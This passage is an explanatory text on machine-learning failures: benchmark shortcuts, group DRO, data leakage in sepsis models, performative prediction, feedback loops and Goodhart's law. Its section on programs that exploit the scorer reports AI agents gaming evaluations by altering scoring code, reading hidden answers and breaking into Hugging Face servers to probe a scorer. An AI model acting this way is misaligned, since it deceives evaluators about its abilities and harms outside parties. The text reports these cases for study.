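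The researchers then changed the answer options to find out where the extra 18 points came from. Reordering the options reduced GPT-5's score without images to 32%. Replacing all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions reduced it to 20%, the same as guessing. When GPT-5 had the images, the same replacement made the questions easier and raised its score to 91%. GPT-5 therefore seems to have learned which sets of options go with which answers. It may also have memorised some of the questions, since many are on the internet.

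*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) found that four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy, on average, on six widely used benchmarks without the images. The models often described the missing image in detail. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on the public questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark. On questions it had not seen, it beat all the leading multimodal models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

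These results are a serious problem for the benchmarks, but a model that can guess answers without seeing the image may still use the image when it has one. A better test of whether it does is to keep the question the same and change the image.

Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, tested eight systems with publicly available weights on 2,548 yes-or-no questions. They replaced a patient's X-ray with one from another patient for whom the correct answer was the opposite. Four of the six systems that received images clearly used them, but these four changed only about half of the answers they had originally got right. The fifth answered "yes" whatever the image showed. The sixth sometimes changed its answers, but about as often when the correct answer stayed the same as when it was reversed.

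A medical language model that received only the questions scored 55.3%, higher than two of the multimodal systems. It scored 91.8% on one part of the test because the correct answer to every question there was "yes". On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

The leading commercial models may use images better than these systems. However, in a similar test, Gu and colleagues gave each of 40 questions a new image that made one of the wrong options correct, and GPT-5's score fell from 83% to 52%. The researchers acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to interpret.

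Test designers can also remove clues that give away the answer. *MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a group of open models averaged 62.6% on six sets of medical questions. Their average fell to 54.0% without the images and to 29.7% with only the answer options. In 306 of the questions, the correct option was longer or more specific than all the others. When the researchers edited the options to remove this clue, accuracy fell by 6.6 percentage points.

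Wang and colleagues then built a set of 1,000 questions with fewer shortcuts, on which models scored only 5.2% without the images. That is suspiciously low, since random guessing would score 20% on one of the collections the questions came from. The set probably favours questions that the tested models happened to get wrong without the images, so other models may find clues that these missed. The researchers call the set "shortcut-mitigated" and don't claim that it is free of shortcuts.

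### Training for the worst group

If builders know which shortcut to expect, they can change the objective so that relying on it no longer pays. A widely used method is *group distributionally robust optimisation*, or group DRO. The builders divide the training cases into groups, and the computer minimises the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_{w} \; \max_{g} \; \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} \ell\big(f_w(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

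Here g is a group and n_g is the number of cases in it. When a small group has the highest average loss, it has as much influence as a large group would, unlike in ordinary training.

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) tested the method on Waterbirds, a data set they built by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds, with most water birds on water and most land birds on land. The task is to classify each bird as a water bird or a land bird. The two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups, and only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a water bird on land. A model that got those 56 wrong and everything else right would have an accuracy of 98.8% on the training set.

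The table gives accuracy on new pictures, for all pictures together and for the group with the lowest accuracy.

| Training method | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Ordinary, strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Group DRO | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Group DRO, strong penalty on large weights | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Group DRO, training stopped early | 93.2% | 86.0% |

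Group DRO works much better with a penalty on large weights because a big neural network can memorise its training pictures. Once it has memorised all 56 water birds on land, their training loss is close to zero and group DRO has nothing left to improve, even if the network still gets new ones wrong. The penalty prevents memorisation, so the network has to trade accuracy on some groups for accuracy on others. With the penalty, ordinary training gives up accuracy on the small group, and its worst-group accuracy falls to 21.3%, while group DRO preserves accuracy on that group.

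The improvement from 60% to about 85% comes with very little loss of average accuracy, so group DRO is a good choice when it is available. But someone has to record the group of every training picture, which here means labelling the backgrounds. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) reports that group DRO did no better than ordinary training's 60% when only some of the Waterbirds pictures had group labels, but reached 83% when all of them did.

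The method also protects only the groups its builders thought of. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) describes tests in which the mix of species changed within the smallest Waterbirds group. Most methods then had notably lower accuracy on their worst group. The paper also points out that the original data, though carefully constructed, labels three species of land birds as water birds.

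### Answers that arrive too early

A shortcut can come from a real pattern in the world, such as cows standing on grass. *Leakage* is a fault in how builders put the data together, where the features or the test contain information that will not be available when people use the model. For example, the email provider's archive might record whether the recipient opened each message. This would help predict which messages people reported as spam, but the filter has to sort each message before anyone can open it.

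Leakage can also affect the test set. If a patient's X-rays are split between the training and test sets, a model can score well by recognising the patient. Zech and colleagues avoided this at Mount Sinai and the NIH by keeping all of a patient's X-rays in the same set. Leakage is much harder to avoid with language models, because their training text may include the test questions. Asadi and colleagues found that just mentioning a benchmark's name made models significantly more accurate on it, which suggests that they had already learned something about that benchmark.

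A well-known medical dispute about leakage concerns a model that warns hospital staff about patients at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat within hours. Epic Systems, which makes record-keeping software for American hospitals, released the model in 2018. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but researchers at the University of Michigan measured 0.63 in 2021. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for external tests.

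*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists several possible reasons for the first model's poor results. One is that the model used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the model may have been partly predicting sepsis from the doctors' suspicions.

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 patients develop sepsis. Doctors order antibiotics for 80 of them and for 90 of the other 900 patients. A model that gives a high score to everyone with an antibiotic order, and a low score to everyone else, ranks a random sepsis patient above a random other patient in 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, of pairs. It gives both the same score in another 26%. Its AUC is therefore 0.85, which looks excellent, but every alert comes after a doctor has acted. If researchers count only the scores from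 before the order, all the patients have the same score and the AUC is 0.5.

The antibiotic order is in the patient's record when the model produces its score, so using it as an input is not leakage in the strictest sense. But the alert is meant to help doctors before they suspect sepsis, when the order doesn't exist yet.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can adjust using their own records. Wong and colleagues tested it on about 227,000 visits at four health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version. The AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when the researchers counted only scores from before staff first showed that they suspected sepsis by ordering antibiotics, a culture (a laboratory test for infection) or a lactate blood test. But at a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only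 13% to 26% of the patients the model flagged had sepsis.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, found a less favourable result in about 198,000 visits to hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system. Under Sepsis-3, a common definition, the second version had an AUC of 0.89 overall but only 0.75 before the first lactate order. The two figures may not be entirely comparable, because a separate measure of precision rose from 0.24 to 0.38, which suggests that restricting the scores also changed the mix of patients.

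Dutta and colleagues found no fall in AUC when they counted only scores from before the first culture or antibiotic order. This offers limited reassurance because they dated sepsis under Sepsis-3 from the culture or the antibiotics, whichever came first, so their main analysis had probably already excluded most of the later scores.

Together, the two studies suggest that the second version gives some real early warning. But neither can fully separate predicting sepsis from predicting doctors' suspicions, because the label depends on both. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having sepsis only if staff took a culture and gave antibiotics. If nobody noticed a patient's sepsis, the records would show none, and a correct alert would count as a false alarm.

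### Programs that exploit the scorer

A classifier can benefit from leaked answers only if its builders leave them in the data, but a program that can act on its surroundings may find the answers itself or interfere with the scoring. Both are specification gaming, since the program scores well without doing the job. Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 examples of specification gaming by 2020.

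Some of the best-known examples involve evolutionary algorithms, which make many random variations of a program, keep the ones that score best and repeat the process. In 1994 the computer scientist Karl Sims used one to evolve virtual creatures that could reach a target. He expected them to walk or crawl, but the algorithm produced tall, rigid creatures that reached the target by falling over. Sims fixed this by starting taller creatures farther away.

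GenProg, an evolutionary program that repairs software, had to fix a program that sorted lists incorrectly. It produced a version that cut the list short, which eliminated the sorting errors. In another task, the scorer compared the program's output with a file of correct answers. GenProg produced a version that deleted the file and then passed the test.

One of GenProg's random variations happened to delete the file, and the algorithm kept that variation because it got a high score. This required no understanding of the scorer. Finding such a loophole by chance can take a great many attempts, but a computer can make them quickly.

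Human judges can be fooled too. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that people trained by judging videos of its attempts to grasp an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, where it only appeared to be grasping it.

Today's AI agents are language models that can run commands, read files and write programs, including programs that make predictions. Suppose an email provider asks an agent to build a spam filter and grades the filter by its log loss on 1,000 test messages. If the agent can open the file with the correct labels, it can write a filter that looks up each answer. The filter's loss would be almost zero, well below that of any filter that classifies messages without access to the labels, but it would be useless for new mail.

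Specification gaming is a problem for people who test AI agents. In 2025 METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that some recent models had changed the scoring code or copied existing answers while doing software development and AI research tasks. In 2026 this behaviour became a serious obstacle to measurement.

METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model can complete half of the time. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In some cases the model obtained information about hidden tests or expected answers. The estimate depended enormously on how METR counted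 these attempts:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure. This could underestimate the model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, and the confidence interval then extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust.

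All three also depend on METR finding the cheating, because any attempts it missed counted as successes in every row. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate isn't a fixed property of the model. It also warns that a drop in visible misbehaviour in future models might mean they have become better at avoiding detection.

Specification gaming can have consequences beyond a wrong score. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In an investigation published in August, METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

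### Does a classifier game its objective?

Researchers differ in what they call these failures. Geirhos and colleagues use "shortcut learning" broadly enough to include a program that paused Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing. Krakovna and colleagues write about specification gaming mainly in agents, but their definition also seems to fit the pneumonia model, which achieved its literal objective, a low loss on the labels, partly by recognising the hospital.

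Shortcut learning and specification gaming can reasonably be treated as the same problem. In each case, the objective scores an unintended solution as highly as the intended one, so optimising it favours neither. Krakovna and colleagues also count the choice of training environment as part of specifying a task. By the same reasoning, combining X-rays from two hospitals with very different pneumonia rates is a specification error.

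The argument for a narrower term is that a classifier can only output predictions and can't change the test cases, the labels or the scorer. The pneumonia model did rank the X-rays from its two training hospitals well, though for an unhelpful reason. When an agent copies the answers or deletes the file, its score may contain no information about the task. METR's definition of cheating is narrow in this way because it covers only what a model does during an evaluation.

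GenProg is a borderline case. It selected among random variations, much as training selects among weights, and like the spam filter it had no plan. But the program it selected could delete files. GenProg gamed its objective if gaming only requires the ability to affect the scorer, but not if it requires an intention to cheat.

The narrower term seems more useful because the two problems need different solutions. Testing the pneumonia model on X-rays from a third hospital reveals the shortcut, but locking away the scoring code would not fix it. With GenProg, a second test would not help if the program could delete that test's answer file too, so the builders have to put the file where the program can't reach it.

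## Predictions that change what they predict

People act on a model's predictions, and their actions can change the outcomes it is supposed to predict. If a model predicts that a borrower will default, the bank may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. The problem can start before anyone uses the model, because the training data already contain the effects of earlier decisions.

### Treatment hidden in the label

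In the mid-1990s, an American research project tested whether machine learning could help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. The models predicted each patient's risk of death, so that doctors could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one model, which consisted of readable rules, had learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

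The pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than other pneumonia patients. Without hospital treatment, their risk of death would have been much higher.

Suppose 15% of these asthmatic patients would die if they stayed at home, but only 5% die in intensive care. The records contain only the 5% rate, which is below the average of about 11% for all the patients. A model trained on the records correctly predicts the death rate under the hospital's existing practice. But a doctor wants to know what would happen if she sent an asthmatic patient home, and if she follows the model and sends these patients home, their death rate will triple.

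A held-out test set can't reveal this error, because the patients in it received the same treatment. Caruana (2022) notes in slides that the unrepaired model is good for health insurers but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments.

The most accurate models in the project were neural networks, which had an AUC of 0.86 on one data set, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers decided the networks were too risky to use on patients. They could have corrected the asthma error in a neural network, for example by removing the feature, but they couldn't see what else the network had learned. If pregnant women also received especially intensive care, the network might recommend sending them home. In logistic regression, a person can read the weight on asthma and change it.

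Caruana and colleagues later trained a more accurate model that people can still read, using data on 14,199 of the patients. It adds up a separate curve for each feature and a few terms for pairs of features. This model also predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma, chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that these patients too received earlier or more intensive care.

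Reading a model is a useful check, but it catches only patterns that look odd to the reader. If intensive care had reduced the asthmatic patients' risk from very high to average, the model would have given asthma a weight near zero, and probably no one would have questioned it.

### Retraining on the consequences

Once people start using a model, its own predictions begin to affect the data. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call predictions *performative* if they influence the outcomes they are about. Ordinary training assumes that cases come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues instead write the distribution as D(θ), where θ stands for the weights of the model in use. The model's expected loss, or performative risk, is then

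$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta)}\; \ell(Z; \theta)$$

Z is a case, with its features and outcome. The weights appear twice because they determine both the forecasts and the cases being forecast.

When companies retrain, they collect cases that arose under the current model, fit a new model to them, and repeat:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta_t)}\; \ell(Z; \theta)$$

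Suppose 20% of a group of borrowers would default at a bank's lowest interest rate. The bank charges more when it forecasts more risk, and each ten-percentage-point increase in the forecast adds two points to the default rate. The bank first forecasts 20% from its old records and raises the interest rate, and 24% of the borrowers default. It retrains its model and forecasts 24%, and 24.8% default. After a few more rounds, the forecast and the default rate both settle at 25%. The model is now *performatively stable*, which means retraining it on the data that results from its use gives the same model.

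Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining always settles if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Here ε is the most the data can shift per unit change in the weights. The loss must curve upwards by at least γ everywhere, and β limits how fast its slope can change as the weights or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ. For the bank, using squared error, γ and β are both 2 and ε is 0.2, so each round leaves a fifth of the distance, which shrinks from 5 points to 1 and then to 0.2.

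If people react too strongly to predictions, retraining may never settle. Suppose a navigation app forecasts whether a road will be jammed. Drivers avoid the road if the app forecasts a jam, so it stays clear, but they all take it if the app forecasts a clear road, so it jams. Retraining switches the app between the two forecasts for ever, and each one is wrong. A constant forecast of a 50% chance of a jam would be off by only half as much.

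The proof also requires a loss that curves upwards in the weights, which neural networks generally don't have. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) therefore treats the data as depending on a model's predictions instead of its weights.

A stable model doesn't necessarily have the lowest loss. At the bank's stable forecast of 25%, the Brier score is 0.1875. If the bank forecast 16.7% instead, it would charge less interest, 23.3% of borrowers would default, and the Brier score would fall to 0.183. The forecast would be nearly seven percentage points too low, but outcomes are easier to predict when the default rate is further from 50%, and this lowers the score by more than the error raises it.

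Borrowers in this group would benefit from the lower forecast. But suppose another group has a 60% default rate at the lowest interest rate and reacts in the same way. The stable forecast is 75%, but forecasting 83% gives the lowest error and raises the actual default rate to 77%. The bank would improve its score by causing more defaults.

Both groups follow a coin-tossing example in *Performative Prediction*. The stable forecast differs from 50% by μ/(1 − ε), and the forecast with the lowest loss, called the performative optimum, differs by μ/(1 − 2ε). Here μ is how far from 50% the default rate would be if the bank forecast 50%. For both groups, μ and ε are 0.2. If predictions affect outcomes only weakly, the stable forecast and the optimum are close together.

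The bank can't tell from either of them whether it should use the model at all. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that Perdomo and colleagues don't consider the case where no model is in use, so their framework can't define the effect of introducing one. In the first group, 20% of borrowers would default if everyone paid the lowest rate, and 25% default under the stable model.

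### Patrols and recorded crime

Predictions can also distort the data without changing what people do. Predictive policing software uses past incidents to forecast where crime will happen, and police forces send more patrols there. Arrests are already a biased label for crime, and the software also influences where police make the next arrests.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, study a simple case with one officer and two districts. Each day the officer visits one district, chosen at random in proportion to the incidents recorded so far. If the officer finds a crime there, it goes into the records.

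Suppose both districts have the same amount of crime, and the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to either. By chance, the records start with six incidents in district A and four in district B. Over the next 100 days, the officer will spend about 60 days in A and 40 in B, and find about six crimes in A and four in B. The new data seem to confirm that A has 60% of the crime.

The share of patrols eventually settles, but it can settle almost anywhere. Ensign and colleagues show that the long-run share is a random draw from a beta distribution whose parameters are the two starting counts. If A starts with six and B with four, A has about a 27% chance of permanently getting more than 70% of the patrols, and B has about a 25% chance of getting more than half. The result depends on the starting counts and early luck, not on the true crime rates.

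If the crime rates differ even slightly, the loop is worse. Suppose the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. B should get 52.4% of the patrols if they are to be proportional to crime. But B's share of the new records is always a little higher than its share of the patrols, so its share of the patrols keeps rising, and in the long run B gets all the patrols.

Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, because residents can report a crime no matter where the officer is. If reports and the officer's own discoveries have equal weight, the researchers' formula gives B 53.6% of the patrols, which is close to the correct 52.4%. This result assumes that residents of both districts report crime at its true rate. If people in one district rarely call the police, the reports will understate crime there.

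Ensign and colleagues propose a simple correction that randomly discards crimes discovered by patrols, with a probability equal to the district's share of the patrols. In the first example, this would discard 60% of A's six incidents and 40% of B's four. On average, that leaves 2.4 incidents in each district, which correctly shows that they have the same amount of crime.

The researchers simulated two districts in Oakland, California, where estimated drug use would justify sending 56.7% of patrols to the first. Given only the crimes that police discovered, the uncorrected model eventually sent all patrols there, while the corrected model sent close to the justified share. The correction also helped in simulations of the commercial program PredPol, though the results remained noisy.

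The proof and the simulations assume that patrols find crimes at the true rate and never deter any. These results are good evidence that this kind of feedback can overwhelm the data, but they don't measure how much it has affected any real police force. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their correction might fail if recorded incidents don't follow the true crime rates.

### Forecasts that come true

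Feedback can do more direct harm in medicine, where a forecast may determine who gets treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that offers radiotherapy to people with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the hospital wants to give it to fewer patients. It trains a model to predict six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, then treats only the patients with the best predicted chance of survival.

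Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the model rules them out for radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients who would benefit and continues to give it to those who wouldn't.

The table adds invented survival rates, for equal numbers of patients with each kind of tumour.

| | Survival, slow-growing tumours | Survival, fast-growing tumours | Model's AUC |
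|---|---|---|---|
| Before: everyone gets radiotherapy | 60% | 40% | 0.60 |
| After: only slow-growing tumours get it | 60% | 20% | 0.71 |

Withholding treatment because of the model's predictions causes 20 extra deaths among every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours. The model's AUC improves because it already ranked these patients as less likely to survive, and the extra deaths make that ranking more accurate.

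A model's AUC can also fall because the model helps patients. Suppose no one with a high risk of a heart attack has been getting a certain drug, and doctors start prescribing it to patients for whom a model forecasts a 30% risk. If the drug halves their risk, it brings them closer to the low-risk group, and the AUC falls. A hospital that monitored only accuracy might then withdraw a model that was preventing heart attacks. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore conclude that interpreting a change in AUC after deployment requires knowing how doctors treated patients before.

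One might hope that calibration would be a better guide. In the radiotherapy example it does give a warning, since the model forecasts 40% survival for fast-growing tumours and only 20% of those patients survive. But van Amsterdam and colleagues show that good calibration both before and after deployment is a bad sign. Let f(x) be the forecast for patients with feature x. If it is calibrated in both periods, then

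$$P(\text{survival} \mid x, \text{old treatment}) = f(x) = P(\text{survival} \mid x, \text{new treatment})$$

The survival rate for these patients is therefore the same under both policies. Either the model has not changed their treatment, or the change made no difference to survival. A model that stays calibrated in this way has not improved anyone's treatment, so a useful model should become less calibrated when doctors act on it.

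The proof covers a single yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. With more features, calibration would be even less informative, because a forecast could stay correct on average while the new policy helped some of the patients who received it and harmed others.

Retraining can remove the warning but leave the harm in place. If the hospital retrains the model on the new records, the model will forecast 20% survival for fast-growing tumours. It will be well calibrated, have an AUC of 0.71 and be performatively stable, while patients still miss out on a treatment that would help them.

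Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen and find it in simulations with realistic treatment effects, but they don't identify a hospital where it has happened. The conditions for it exist, since doctors use the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook.

Withholding treatment also makes it harder to discover that a forecast is out of date. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that refuses ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood, to patients with less than a 10% chance of survival. If the technology improved, some of these patients might benefit. But none of them would receive it, so the hospital's records wouldn't show the improvement.

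A forecast may hide information even if it changes nobody's outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) discusses predictions that affect only how an outcome comes about. For example, doctors may withdraw treatment because they expect a patient to die, when he would have died even with treatment. His death appears to confirm the forecast, but nobody can tell from the record whether treatment would have saved him.

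### People who respond to the score

The people a model classifies may also change their behaviour to get a better result. Researchers call this *strategic classification*. For example, a spammer can cut the links in a message from three to one. This lowers the spam probability from 90% to 60% under the spam filter's original weights, although the message is still spam. If the provider then retrains the filter, links will be a weaker sign of spam, and the filter will probably rely more on whether the sender is unknown. This makes things worse for legitimate strangers, such as a small firm writing to a new customer.

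Perdomo and colleagues treat this as a special case of performative prediction. In their simulation of a lender, applicants can change some features, such as how many credit lines they have open, but not others, such as age. Applicants change each of the features they control in proportion to its weight in the model, without changing their risk of default. Repeated retraining converges if applicants respond weakly enough.

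According to *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), most models of strategic behaviour begin with what people want, while performative prediction only assumes that the data respond smoothly to changes in the model. That assumption covers more situations, but it can't distinguish cheating from improvement. A loan applicant who pays off her debts may really become less likely to default, and a lender should welcome that response.

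Using a score to make decisions can encourage harmful behaviour. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, discuss Life Years from Transplant (LYFT), a proposed score for allocating donated kidneys based on how long patients were predicted to live after a transplant. Younger patients can generally expect to live longer, so someone whose kidneys failed at 40 would have a better chance of a transplant than if their kidneys had lasted until 60. The score would therefore give people with kidney disease a reason to take less care of their kidneys.

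This incentive may be weak in practice, since kidney failure is a lot to risk for a better place in the queue, and Wang and colleagues offer no evidence that patients would respond to it. But if some did, checking the score's accuracy would not reveal the problem. A person who gets a transplant at 40 will probably live longer afterwards than one who gets it at 60, so the predictions would still be correct.

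### Could a model gain by making people predictable?

The bank in the earlier example could improve its score by pushing one group's default rate up to 77%. Ordinary retraining doesn't find this solution, because each round takes the latest defaults as given and fits the forecast to them. But if the bank tried several forecasts on different borrowers for a year and kept the one with the lowest error, it would choose the forecast that made defaults easier to predict, even if nobody intended that.

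*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) investigates when this happens. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is a change that a program causes in the data through its own behaviour. A program has an incentive to cause such a shift whenever doing so would improve its score. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive hidden if training doesn't lead the program to act on it.

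In one small test, a learner made two predictions at each step. Zero was the best forecast for both, but predicting more than 0.5 for one target made the other perfectly predictable at the next step. A learner trained in the ordinary way passed the test by predicting close to zero, because ordinary training adjusts weights to reduce the current error without accounting for their effect on later data.

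The results changed when the researchers added *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and makes small random changes to the copies' training settings. Learners that had made their own later targets easier to predict scored well and were copied, so large populations often failed the test.

The researchers also simulated a news recommender that predicts which articles users will click. In the simulation, showing an article increases interest in its topic, and users leave if they dislike what they see. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but it also changed users' interests more and the mix of users faster. This happened only in learners with an accuracy above about 60%, which suggests that less accurate ones could not exploit the effect.

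Besides influencing its data, a learner therefore usually needs a training process that rewards the results of that influence, and it has to be good enough to benefit. But the outer round of selection isn't always necessary. In a related test, Q-learning, a method that learns from rewards, failed in three of five runs even though the researchers had set it to consider only the immediate reward.

Krueger and colleagues tried moving learners between copies of the environment, so that a learner that made one copy easier would not be there to benefit. This worked in the small tests but not in the news simulation.

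These results come entirely from 2020 simulations in which the researchers had built in the effects on users. They show that selection can exploit such effects, but not that a real recommender has done so. The later studies of social media feeds do not settle this, because they measured what people saw, wanted and felt, not whether people had become easier to predict. The risk still seems worth testing for, since a company that runs several versions of a recommender for a month and keeps the best-scoring one is doing a similar kind of selection by hand.

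### Testing the decision instead of the forecast

Higher bail may itself make a defendant more likely to reoffend, according to research that Wang and colleagues cite. A court could therefore do harm by setting higher bail for everyone with a high risk score, even if the scores are accurate.

The most reliable check is a randomised trial of the model in use. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomly assigning clinicians to work with or without the model and comparing their patients' outcomes. In the radiotherapy example, such a trial would reveal the fall in survival, whatever happened to the AUC. Where a trial isn't possible, a hospital can compare outcomes before and after it introduces the model, but other changes in care over the same period may distort the comparison. Van Amsterdam and colleagues criticise American and European regulators' guidance for recommending monitoring that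 focuses mainly on predictive performance.

Trials can show whether a whole programme works. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, cite a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, where an advising programme that used student data raised the graduation rate by seven percentage points. By contrast, an observational study of a Wisconsin system that warns schools which pupils may drop out suggested weak or no effects. The Georgia trial can't separate the benefit of the data from that of the advice, but a university deciding whether to adopt the programme mainly needs to know whether the combination works.

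Builders can also change what the model predicts. It can estimate each patient's probability of survival with and without treatment, rather than a single probability, and doctors can then treat the patients whose survival treatment would improve most. In the radiotherapy example, treatment raises the probability by 20 percentage points for patients with fast-growing tumours and by zero for those with slow-growing ones, so the hospital would treat the patients with fast-growing tumours.

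Such estimates require data on similar patients who did and didn't receive the treatment. If every asthmatic patient goes to intensive care, the records can't show what would happen to them at home, and sending some home at random to find out would be unethical. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions have influenced. This reduces the feedback but also leaves less data to learn from.

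Predicting a better target makes no difference if nobody acts on the predictions. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot study of a tool that recommended programmes for jobseekers based on how much each programme was likely to help. The researchers chose at random which caseworkers could use the tool, but the caseworkers largely ignored its recommendations.

A small trial may also miss reactions that appear only when a model is in general use. If a few hospitals had tried LYFT for a year, people in the early stages of kidney disease would have had little reason to change how they looked after their kidneys. They would have had a reason only if they expected the score to decide who got a transplant years later.

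## How harm grows as a proxy is optimised harder

A proxy can pass a small trial and fail later because somebody optimises it harder. If a company uses a test to choose between two job applicants, a few flaws in the test do little harm. If it uses the same test to find the best of 10,000, it may end up with the applicant who benefited most from the flaws.

As a proxy is optimised harder, performance on the actual goal usually improves at first. It may then level off, or get worse while the proxy keeps improving. Even when it is getting worse, it may still be better than it would have been with no optimisation, so a fall from the best point is less serious than a fall below the starting point.

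Using a predictor's scores to select applicants, posts or plans is often riskier than fitting the predictor to past cases, because the highest scores tend to belong to unusual cases, and the predictor has had little data on those.

### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the simplest, *regressional* Goodhart, with a team that chooses basketball players by height alone. Height is only partly correlated with skill, so the tallest candidate is probably not the best player. In *extremal* Goodhart, optimisation goes beyond the range where the correlation holds. Being tall helps in basketball, but someone of record-breaking height may have a medical condition that makes it hard to run.

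*Causal* Goodhart occurs when somebody changes the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal, such as a coach giving the team thick-soled shoes. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises *adversarial* Goodhart as adversaries trying to game the proxy. For example, candidates who knew about the height rule might wear thick soles themselves. Most of the formal models concern regressional and extremal Goodhart.

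El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) point out in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that overfitting is a case of Goodhart's law. The proxy is the training error. Suppose the email provider tries 1,000 filters that each classify messages by coin toss, and keeps the one that does best on 100 archived messages. That filter will probably get about 66 of them right, but it will get only about half of new messages right.

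Training a real filter for too long can also increase its error on new mail. But modern neural networks often fit their training data perfectly and still predict new cases well. El-Mhamdi and Hoang acknowledge that their theory doesn't explain why.

### A goal plus an error

The simplest mathematical model treats the proxy M as the goal G plus an error ξ:

$$M = G + \xi$$

Suppose applicants' ability has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and so does the error in their test scores, independently of ability. The expected ability of an applicant who scores 3 is then only 1.5. Ability and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so on average each accounts for half of a high score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula, which for means of 0 is

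$$E[G \mid M = m] = m \cdot \frac{\operatorname{Var}(G)}{\operatorname{Var}(G) + \operatorname{Var}(\xi)}$$

An ability of 1.5 is only half the applicant's score of 3, but it is still higher than that of about 93% of applicants. A more accurate test would narrow the gap between score and ability. If the error variance were 0.25 instead of 1, the expected ability would be 2.4.

Choosing from more applicants widens the gap between the top scorer's score and ability. The top scorer among 10 applicants has an average score of 2.2 and an average ability of 1.1, while the top scorer among 10,000 averages 5.4 and 2.7. The gap more than doubles, but so does ability, so the company still gains by testing more people. If errors are normally distributed and independent of the goal, harder optimisation gives smaller and smaller improvements but never does damage.

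### When a few errors are enormous

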